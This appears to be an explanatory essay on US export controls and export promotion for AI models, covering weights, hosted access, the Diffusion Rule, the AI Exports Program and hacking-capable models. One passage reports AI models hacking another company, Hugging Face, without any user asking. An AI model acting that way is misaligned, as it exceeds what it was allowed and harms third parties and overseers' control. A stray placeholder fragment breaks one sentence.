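# US export policy for AI models, and whether open export survives once frontier models are treated as national-security assets

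## What it means to export an AI model

The US Department of Commerce both promotes and restricts the sale of American artificial intelligence abroad. One arm of the department markets American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers, while another, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can forbid a sale. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes both aims in one sentence, pairing "promoting the global adoption of American technology" with keeping sensitive technology away from those who would threaten US security.

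From 2022, BIS used its powers over AI almost entirely to control chips. But in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline worldwide for 18 days. Arguments about such decisions are easily confused because "exporting a model" can mean several different transactions, and a rule that covers one may not cover the others.

### Weights, hosted access and outputs

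An AI model is a program together with a very large set of numbers. The program, called the architecture, specifies a series of mathematical operations, and the numbers, called weights, determine what those operations produce. A developer obtains the weights by training the model, which means running vast quantities of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. Before training, the model's output is meaningless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the only rule the United States has written specifically for the export of weights, notes that outsiders can often read about an architecture or reverse-engineer it, and that this may be much easier than training new weights.

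The weights are the part of a model worth stealing, and they are just a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and can strip out its safeguards more easily than a user without the weights could. Nobody can recall a copy. BIS argued that a single diversion could be enough to spread a model widely, because the holder can duplicate the file and send it anywhere at once.

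Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers may type into a chat application or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests automatically. Ordinary users access frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, this way unless the developer has published the weights. The provider can monitor traffic, refuse requests and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this to someone running a private copy.

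Outputs are what the model sends back, such as a translation, working code, or a list of flaws in a piece of software. Nearly all are harmless, but an output can be sensitive whether or not the model itself is controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the same three objects of control and points out that US export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon arguably fits that definition. Outputs in bulk can also transfer some of a model's capability. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the original model's weights.

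### One request from Paris to Virginia

Suppose an engineer in Paris asks an American model, hosted in Virginia, to find the fault in a page of code.

Her computer encrypts the page and sends it across the Atlantic. So far only her own material has crossed a border, and it has moved *into* the United States.

In Virginia, the provider's software checks her account, splits her text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers. The chips, which already hold the model's weights in memory, combine these numbers with the weights layer by layer to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights stay in the building throughout.

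The answer, perhaps a few kilobytes of text, then travels back to Paris, and nothing else leaves the country. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, a user in her position never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and lawyers dispute whether the exchange is an export.

Small changes to this example change what is transferred. The provider might install a copy of the weights in a data centre outside Paris to give European customers faster replies. The whole model would then have left the United States, although the engineer would notice only the difference in speed. A French citizen on a work visa might instead join the provider's staff in Virginia and open the weights file there. The law can treat this as an export to France even though nothing leaves the United States. Or the engineer's employer might send the model millions of requests and train a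 rival model on the replies.

An official who wants to "control the model" must therefore choose whether to control its weights, hosted access to it, or its outputs. A control on weights does not affect the engineer's subscription. A control on hosted access can apply to her only if the provider knows who and where she is, and a nationality rule also requires the provider to know which passport she holds. A control on outputs lets her keep the subscription but depends on filters that can tell dangerous answers from routine ones. Filtering is difficult when the model finds a fault in code, because the same answer can be used to repair the program or to attack it.

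### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations govern goods, software and technology, including many items with both civil and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR", apart from a list of exclusions. This means the item falls under the regulations' jurisdiction, but the seller does not necessarily need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction.

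Whether a seller needs one depends on four facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in a brochure for new exporters: what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. If one of them changes, the answer may change. The Postal Service has to explain all this to people posting parcels, and USPS_PLACEHOLDER

USPS's *BIS Export License Requirements* simplifies the procedure to a few steps. The sender looks the item up on the Commerce Control List and, if it is listed, checks its entry against a chart of countries. If the chart indicates a licence requirement, the sender looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. The sender applies for a licence only if no exception fits.

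Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number. BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as distinct from equipment or software. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most places without a licence.

US export controls don't cover published technology or software. Material counts as published once the public can obtain it and share it without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, normally qualifies. But the exclusion is a policy choice, and BIS has narrowed it before. Files that let a machine tool or 3D printer make a firearm remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

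The deemed-export rule covers the French employee in Virginia. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person inspect the material or discussing it with them can count as a release. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so it would not have covered weights if BIS had classed them as object code rather than technology.

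BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a stated transaction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists these letters alongside other notices BIS uses to warn companies about particular foreign customers. A letter can cover items that were not controlled the day before. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before the public rule of 7 October on chip sales to China. Fischer, the lawyer in that report, complained that the items in the letters were on no control list and that treatment was uneven. Letters are faster than rules, but a competitor selling a similar product may have no way of knowing what a letter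 requires.

### How weights came onto the control list and left it

In its last week, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list under a new entry, 4E091. The change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule was effective from 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Much of it concerned chips, and it sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) summarises as increased access for the first, lower levels of access for the second and restriction for the third.

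It covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, an operation being one step of arithmetic. The rule included a worked example for a simple network. With N weights, pushing one piece of data forward through the network takes about 2N operations, and working out the corrections takes another 4N. For D pieces of data the total is

C = 6ND.

By that formula, training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the control to apply. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished synthetic data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, those used to train it.

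BIS chose computation because it tracks performance reasonably well and developers decide how much to use before they begin training. Officials called it a proxy and promised to consider better measures. They set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored on servers around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

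Open-weight models were exempt. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. Since published technology was outside the EAR anyway, this exemption mostly restated existing law. It did add something for companies that take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. They stayed exempt until the extra training exceeded 25 per cent of the relevant total or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. (The explanatory preface has 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has the larger figure.)

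A less obvious exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one. If C is the computation that went into a closed model, and C(open) is what the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model, the entry applied only when

C ≥ max(10²⁶, C(open)).

The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could get an equally capable one for free. But the exemption meant that the threshold would rise with every sufficiently strong open release. It also had no nationality test, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by publishing its own weights. The entry protected a lead over open models, so if open models had reached a dangerous level, closed models of the same strength would have been exempt as well.

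Above the threshold, weights needed a licence for export to any destination. BIS would presume denial for most destinations and approval for eighteen allied or friendly ones, including France. Companies headquartered in those eighteen or in the United States could also use an exception to hold weights without applying for a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, provided that they met security conditions. The American provider could have used it to open its data centre outside Paris. It could also have let its French employee work with the weights, because BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for staff of US and allied companies. The same entry also covered weights trained abroad on chips under US control.

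BIS deliberately imposed "no new restrictions" on hosted access. Officials wanted to control where the weights were physically stored while letting people around the world keep using the models through applications and APIs.

The rule stayed in place when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule nearly four months later, on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Rozenshtein is therefore wrong to write that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, and even the May action was only an announcement. BIS's copy of the regulations current on 17 August 2026 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights, including its reference to 4E091. When Commerce acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on other provisions.

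The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that BIS had never enforced it. BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order has substituted for AI in government documents. The new controls concern chips. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. No comparable control covers a foreigner's remote use of a model, and the repeal left the control list with no entry for model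 weights.

### Securitisation and the four stances

Securitisation is the shift from handling a matter as commercial to handling it as a question of national security, under exceptional powers. The term comes from international relations and does not imply that the threat is imaginary. It draws attention to who decides and by what procedure. The Diffusion Rule already treated weights as a security matter, but it had a public threshold, listed exceptions and a request for comments, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into force before any comments arrived. A confidential letter to one company is a more securitised measure. Another sign of securitisation is who writes the rules. BIS described its November 2026 chip rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The shift can also reverse, as it did for weights in May 2025.

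Washington could take one of four positions on foreign access to American models. Under *open export*, companies sell their models abroad on nearly the same terms as at home. Under *tiered access*, most foreigners get safeguarded or older models, and only approved users get the strongest. Under *access as leverage*, Washington grants or withholds models to win diplomatic, commercial or technical concessions. Under *withdrawal*, companies withhold their strongest models from all foreign users, including allies.

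These stances are adapted from Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024). He interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics and found three strategies: diffusion, leverage and control. Diffusion corresponds to open export and was supported mainly by businesses and by analysts who expected powerful AI to arrive gradually. Control appealed to security officials who expected it soon. But his version of control still gave access to a small group of close allies, so it is closer to tiered access than to withdrawal. The distinction between those two has become more important since he wrote, because a provider of hosted models can sell a customer last year's model and withhold this year's, which is much harder once the customer holds the weights.

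Winter-Levy called his categories crude and allowed that someone might favour controls on chips but oppose them on software. A government can likewise apply the four stances differently to each object. The Diffusion Rule combined tiered access to weights with open export of hosted use. The June 2026 letter applied to every foreign national, wherever they were, and amounted to withdrawal of hosted access to two models.

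## How the United States promotes AI exports

The Trump administration made selling American AI abroad a declared aim in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan that month, it told the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for American allies, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. A full-stack package bundles hardware, data services, models, security and applications, so a foreign buyer can get them all from one group of sellers. On 23 July President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave Commerce 90 days to set up a programme for such packages.

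Under the plan that launched the sales drive, the State Department and the federal export-finance agencies were to help with deals "that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", according to the passage quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*. Washington therefore kept a say over which sales it would support.

### The case for selling widely

*U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists two aims for the order, which are to advance American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. Almost any foreign sale serves the first aim, but only a sale to someone who might otherwise have bought from China serves the second. Much of the later dispute about the programme is about this difference.

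Supporters of export promotion usually begin with market share. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the "AI in a box" packages that Alibaba and Huawei now market. The companies say these combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models for buyers with limited technical skill. Chinese models have also spread outside these packages. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice. By 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world's customers, because companies with their own contracts with OpenAI or Microsoft don't need it. But its users can easily switch models, so a cheap rival would probably gain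 ground there early.

Market share is worth more if it lasts, and a ministry that has moved its records into one supplier's cloud and trained its staff on that supplier's tools will find it expensive to leave. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept this part of the argument in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, written for Just Security before the first applications were due. They fear a repeat of what happened with 5G mobile networks, with Chinese equipment built into critical digital systems across the developing world. The first Trump administration responded to Chinese telecoms companies with the Clean Network, which promoted trusted vendors and proposed to back them financially. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* treats the AI programme as an extension of that idea.

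The argument about standards is vaguer. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, wants the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to a statement from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme. The programme's most concrete standards concern cybersecurity. Applicants must name the American security standards their package would meet, or comparable ones suited to the buyer's market.

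Another argument for exports is economic. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes this case in its title, and Kimmitt also talks about high-value American jobs. Foreign revenue also helps developers pay for research on their next model, since training a model costs the same however many customers it ends up with. This argument is weaker for bundles, because much of the buyer's money may go to whoever supplies the chips and the data centre.

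### Who can apply, and with what

Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, 90 days after the order, according to Abrams's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. It began by asking companies for comments. A 17 November notice in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* extended that phase at industry's request. On 16 March 2026 Commerce announced that applications would open on 1 April and close after 90 days. By then the rollout had suffered delays and some confusion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026).

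Commerce planned for two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team with a complete package and no particular buyer. US officials put its package on a menu they show to foreign governments and companies. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and needs to supply only the layers that deal requires. Commerce started with pre-set consortia and set out the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

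Each consortium must have an "anchor member", which submits the proposal and answers to Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with no foreign parent and with experience selling abroad. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must also belong to the consortium. A consortium needs no particular legal form and has no minimum size, and a company can join more than one.

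The package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labelling, meaning the tools that collect, clean and prepare data
3. AI models and systems
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or government administration

The buyer need not take all five. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* pointed out that the government had not explained whether an "export" meant hardware sold to foreigners, cloud services run by Americans, or both. The call partly settles this by including cloud services in the first layer, and a consortium can apparently qualify without shipping any chips. IFP preferred cloud services, which it considered quicker to deploy, more secure and harder for customers to drop.

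The rules on American content and ownership differ by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from US manufacturing. Commerce does not automatically disqualify packages that fall short of this threshold or guarantee selection to those that meet it. For models, American persons or entities must own and control at least 51 per cent of the entity that holds the intellectual property.

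The test is easier for open-weight models, since a qualifying American company can take a foreign one and provide the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A consortium could therefore build on a French model but not a Chinese one, because Commerce excludes open-weight models from developers in "countries of concern", a statutory category that includes China. Companies from those countries also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

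Commerce can make an exception for a foreign company that it designates a "National Champion Enterprise". Such a company may supply the models or the largest part of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. For example, a French developer with this designation could provide a closed model for a package aimed at France but not for one aimed at Germany.

The review has two stages. First, Commerce's National AI Center receives the proposals, and the department checks that each is complete. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) now presents the center under its new name. Commerce then consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether the package is in the national interest. Officials consider compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of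 the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. They use no fixed scoring formula and do not cap the number of packages, so applicants do not formally compete for places.

### What designation brings

A designated package can receive four kinds of help. US officials may introduce the consortium to foreign governments and argue for it in particular deals, present it at programme events, give its export licence applications priority, and refer it to federal lenders. Commerce promises "one or more" of these, and only when officials judge the help to be in the US interest.

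The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the Export-Import Bank, the federal export-credit agency, has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity. The bank planned to offer insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term transactions, and direct loans and guarantees for longer ones, according to a document described in EM360Tech's *US-China AI Race*. Each agency that receives a referral still applies its own lending standards and can turn the consortium down.

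Priority in licensing moves an application up the queue, but the call does not relax the test for approval. Priority is most useful for hardware, because chips often need a licence and hosted access to a model normally doesn't. A company that sells only hosted models may gain little from it.

Commerce says designation does not guarantee a licence, finance, any particular form of advocacy, or a buyer. The department can also support rivals, whether or not they are in the programme.

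Under the call, designation does not protect a package from later export controls. The call has no clause preserving the rules in force on the day of designation, and no provision for notice of a change or compensation for a lost sale. Every resulting transaction must comply with the export regulations and any licence conditions. A consortium could win designation in November, sign a contract in January and need a licence for the same product in March.

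Applicants saw an example of this risk while the filing window was still open, when Commerce sent Anthropic its June 2026 letter. The officials who promote packages may also be unable to promise that those who write controls will show restraint. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November 2026 chip rule, and Commerce does not have to consult either of them about designations. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that rule on 15 November, one day before Commerce named its first packages.

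### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The International Trade Administration announced on 6 July that companies had submitted 78 applications (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Official statements described this as above expectations, while former Commerce officials who spoke to Politico had expected far more, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The number alone is weak evidence of demand, since pre-set consortia did not have to identify a buyer.

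Commerce had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. On that schedule, a complete application filed on the last day would have received a decision by about 19 September. The first designations came on 16 November, about eight weeks later.

Commerce designated 33 consortia that day, led by 19 anchor companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The 33 designations equal 42 per cent of the number of applications. Unsuccessful applicants can revise their proposals and reapply.

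The published list of anchors includes Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Armada (2026), which sells computing infrastructure, announced that it too had become a "priority team leader". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, a maker of business software, confirmed its place on 19 November. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program.

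Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce develop their own models, so model developers do lead some packages. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American frontier laboratories, will take part. On the morning of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they might be included, but neither is among the anchors named in later reports by the Free Press Journal and Stan. Either laboratory could still supply another company's package. If its model made up the largest part of the model layer, it would have to be a member of the consortium, but not necessarily its anchor.

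Stan also mentions reports that the government would name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "AI national champions". This cannot be the "National Champion Enterprise" status in the call for proposals, which applies to foreign companies.

The on-demand route opened on 30 November, so companies can now seek support for a single deal without assembling all five layers. Very large sales can also go ahead through direct agreements between governments instead of a preset package. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described one such agreement with Qatar, which allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

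### One package, layer by layer

Promotion and control can apply to the same sale, as with Salesforce's package. The head of Missionforce, Salesforce's government cloud business, leads the bid, and the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The table below lists the components described in Stan's report, except for security, where it gives what the call requires. The last column shows how the export rules apply to each component.

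| Layer | What the package contains | Where a licence could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on US infrastructure | New chips for a data centre abroad may need a licence |
| Data | Informatica, for data governance | Seldom, unless the customer or its purpose is a problem |
| Models | Salesforce's xGen models and models from other companies | A letter to a developer could impose a licence requirement on its model |
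| Security | Privacy and security measures that the anchor must describe | Tools that find software flaws could be sensitive, since attackers can use them too |
| Applications | Agentforce, a platform for running AI agents | A military or intelligence customer could trigger a requirement |

If a foreign health ministry buys this package to answer letters from patients, and the servers are in the United States, Salesforce would probably need no licence, because the ministry is in the same position as the engineer in Paris.

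If the ministry insists on keeping patient records in its own country, the computing power has to be there too, and supplying it may require a licence to export advanced American chips. Whether a licence is needed depends on the chip, the destination and the operator. For example, the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet its reporting conditions. A data centre run by Salesforce or another American company could therefore go ahead where a locally owned one would have to wait for a licence. Designation might shorten the wait, but BIS could still refuse the licence.

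The model layer has no comparable standing barrier, because the control list has no entry for model weights, but a sudden order could still block exports. Salesforce's ordinary products already depend partly on other companies' models. According to Salesforce's *FY26 Q3 Highlights*, customers can build Agentforce agents with OpenAI's models, and the company also offers outside models through Amazon's cloud. If a designated package used such a model and the model's developer received a letter like Anthropic's, the package could lose the model even though Salesforce had received no letter. The developer would probably have to apply for the licence, and it is unclear whether Salesforce's priority would help.

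Salesforce could switch the ministry to xGen or to another outside model. The agents might work less well, and the ministry would have to retest them, but the service could continue. A package built around a single frontier model would have no fallback. Consortia therefore have a reason to offer several models and to avoid relying on the strongest one, which Washington is most likely to restrict.

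### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil mainly object that the programme may be credited with sales that American companies would have made anyway. They want federal support to change the outcome, which economists call additionality. Their example is the first project marketed under the programme, an AI data centre in South Korea. China was unlikely to win there because South Korea is a close US ally with a sophisticated technology sector and existing American suppliers.

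The essay *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* traces the program's problem to the Commerce Department's call for proposals. Commerce left companies to choose their own markets, published no list of priority countries and did not define the national interest. Companies will naturally prefer markets where selling is easy, a pull the essay calls "commercial gravity". It also describes a political pull towards deals that officials and well-connected businesspeople want for their own reasons.

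The criticism of the call is a little too harsh in one respect. Commerce told applicants that they would generally have a stronger case in markets with proven demand, where American engagement could sway a choice between US technology and technology from a country of concern. This is close to the test Winter-Levy and Tawil want, but it is only a preference, and Commerce reserved the right to designate packages for any foreign market.

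The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since January 2025, compared with $73.4 billion in the same period under Biden. These totals are not limited to AI. They also cannot show how many of the buyers would have signed without government advocacy, which is the figure needed to measure the effect of that advocacy.

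An unnecessary designation can reasonably be defended when it leads only to introductions and trade events. Listing Microsoft costs almost nothing, and a sale that would have happened anyway still adds to the American share of the market. The defence is much weaker when the designation brings subsidised loans, or when licensing staff have to put one application ahead of another.

Government support can also put buyers off. Winter-Levy and Tawil point to France's Health Data Hub, a government store of medical data that ran on Microsoft's cloud. France moved it to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over possible US government access to the data. That project had no US government branding, so a package that American diplomats present as part of a national programme may look even more like a way for Washington to gain influence.

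These points lead them to recommend that Commerce publish a list of priority markets, concentrating on large, strategically important countries that might become locked into Chinese systems. Commerce should also ask each company which specific obstacle is blocking a deal and how federal help would remove it, then check the answer. Companies should find most of the opportunities, and the government should start a deal only when it alone can remove the obstacle, such as a foreign bank's need for assurances that no commercial contract can give.

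Under the proposal for those deals, Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency would turn the foreign partner's needs into a written specification, American companies would submit offers, and the partner would choose. Federal lenders would then support the winner. This would give buyers more control and make them less likely to feel that Washington had picked their supplier.

The paper acknowledges that additionality has drawbacks. Deals that need government help are the most likely to fail commercially, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are also the most eager to avoid depending on either China or the United States. A programme that followed the paper's advice would probably close fewer deals and lose money on some of them.

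The November announcement addressed only some of the criticisms of the program. The on-demand route lets companies offer only what a buyer wants, which meets the objection to compulsory full stacks and should help smaller specialists. But reports of the announcement mention neither a list of priority markets nor a test of whether support makes a difference. The known anchor companies are also mostly large ones with extensive foreign sales. Salesforce, for example, does business with more than 30 governments, which is good evidence both that it can deliver and that it can find foreign customers without help.

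It is also unclear who will look for the deals. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), on-demand consortia were to respond to opportunities "identified by the Program", which suggests that officials would choose the opportunities. The later programme page, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, describes teams that industry forms in response to an identified opportunity, but doesn't specify who identifies it. If companies do, the new route could end up supporting the same easy sales, one at a time.

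## Deciding when a model is too sensitive to sell freely

A consortium can sell an American model abroad only while the US government tolerates it. Most models raise no difficulty, because officials don't mind foreigners using a chatbot for tasks such as summarising contracts. They worry when a model lets an ordinary user cause harm that used to require rare expertise. So far, they have worried most about models that can break into computers.

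### Why hacking came first

A model that is good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in programs. Some of these mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider steal data or take over a machine, and code that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. Developers can't simply remove the skill, because customers pay for it when they ask a model to debug their software. Attackers need little besides the model. They can get a copy of the target program and run the model on it all night.

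Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. NDTV reported that the company refused to release it publicly because it could expose vulnerabilities in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Instead, Anthropic gave the Mythos models to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

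The case for giving defenders a model first depends on timing. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks the fix. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage until the patching is done. Early access lets defenders start patching before attackers have the model, but the head start lasts only until someone else builds or steals a comparable one. Intelligence agencies warned in June that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also spoke of months in an open letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

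By June Anthropic was selling the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI later made a similar split. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first.

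Some of the clearest measurements of what Mythos Preview can do come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating for use against future quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours to develop it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second targets a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the 128-bit version. The new attack works against seven rounds and is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human research had achieved, according to Human Progress. Neither attack affected a system in use, and they mattered to officials mainly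 as a sign of what a stronger model might find.

In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht expects the next alarm after hacking to come from biology, as developers apply to the life sciences the methods they perfected on software. Models have also caused harm that no user asked for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and that Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents of its own. These incidents are a reason to secure a model while it is still inside the laboratory, but they have little bearing on whether to sell it to a foreign customer such as a French hospital.

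### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which officials and the laboratories coordinated their statements.

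In a joint statement that each published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates.

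This case is harder than Mythos because the sensitive item is knowledge. Withholding the model from foreign customers would not contain the discovery once someone published it, and anyone who worked out the same mathematics independently would not need the model. The companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Repair is also slow because users have to replace the algorithm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to the new standards in several years' time, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

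Secrecy gives everyone else time to do the same, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how bad the problem is. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, so the models may refuse to help a researcher who has a legitimate reason to test a cipher.

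### Drawing the line by computation or size

Officials who accept that some models are too sensitive to sell freely still need a rule for identifying them. Suppose an American company has just finished Heron, a closed model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. In tests with its safeguards off, Heron writes working exploits for 40 of 50 programs with serious flaws. The best model that anyone can download writes them for 38.

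The simplest rule counts something about how the developer built the model. China's draft export controls of October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, include a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and another of 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. The first number is the same as in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. By the formula from that rule, Heron took

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

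which is 60 per cent of the threshold, and it has a quarter of the necessary parameters. Heron is below both lines.

Under a size rule, a developer knows before training whether its model will be covered, and an inspector with the weights can check by counting them. The rule also requires no secret testing centre. But the parameter count doesn't directly measure what a model can do. LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan released on 30 June, has 1.6 trillion parameters and falls under the size line. Trivium China (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete training on Chinese chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is over the line, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua (2026). Kimi K3 is also a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the weights work on each token, so its total size overstates the computation behind each answer. Moonshot had already published the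 weights in July, so export licensing could not recall them.

A size rule misses compact models like Heron and catches huge models that are bad at hacking. The first problem probably gets worse over time, because better data and training methods get more ability out of each operation, and distillation can pass a large model's skills to a smaller one. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats computation thresholds as proxy terms and discusses the danger of misspecification, a mismatch between what a rule's drafters want and what they write.

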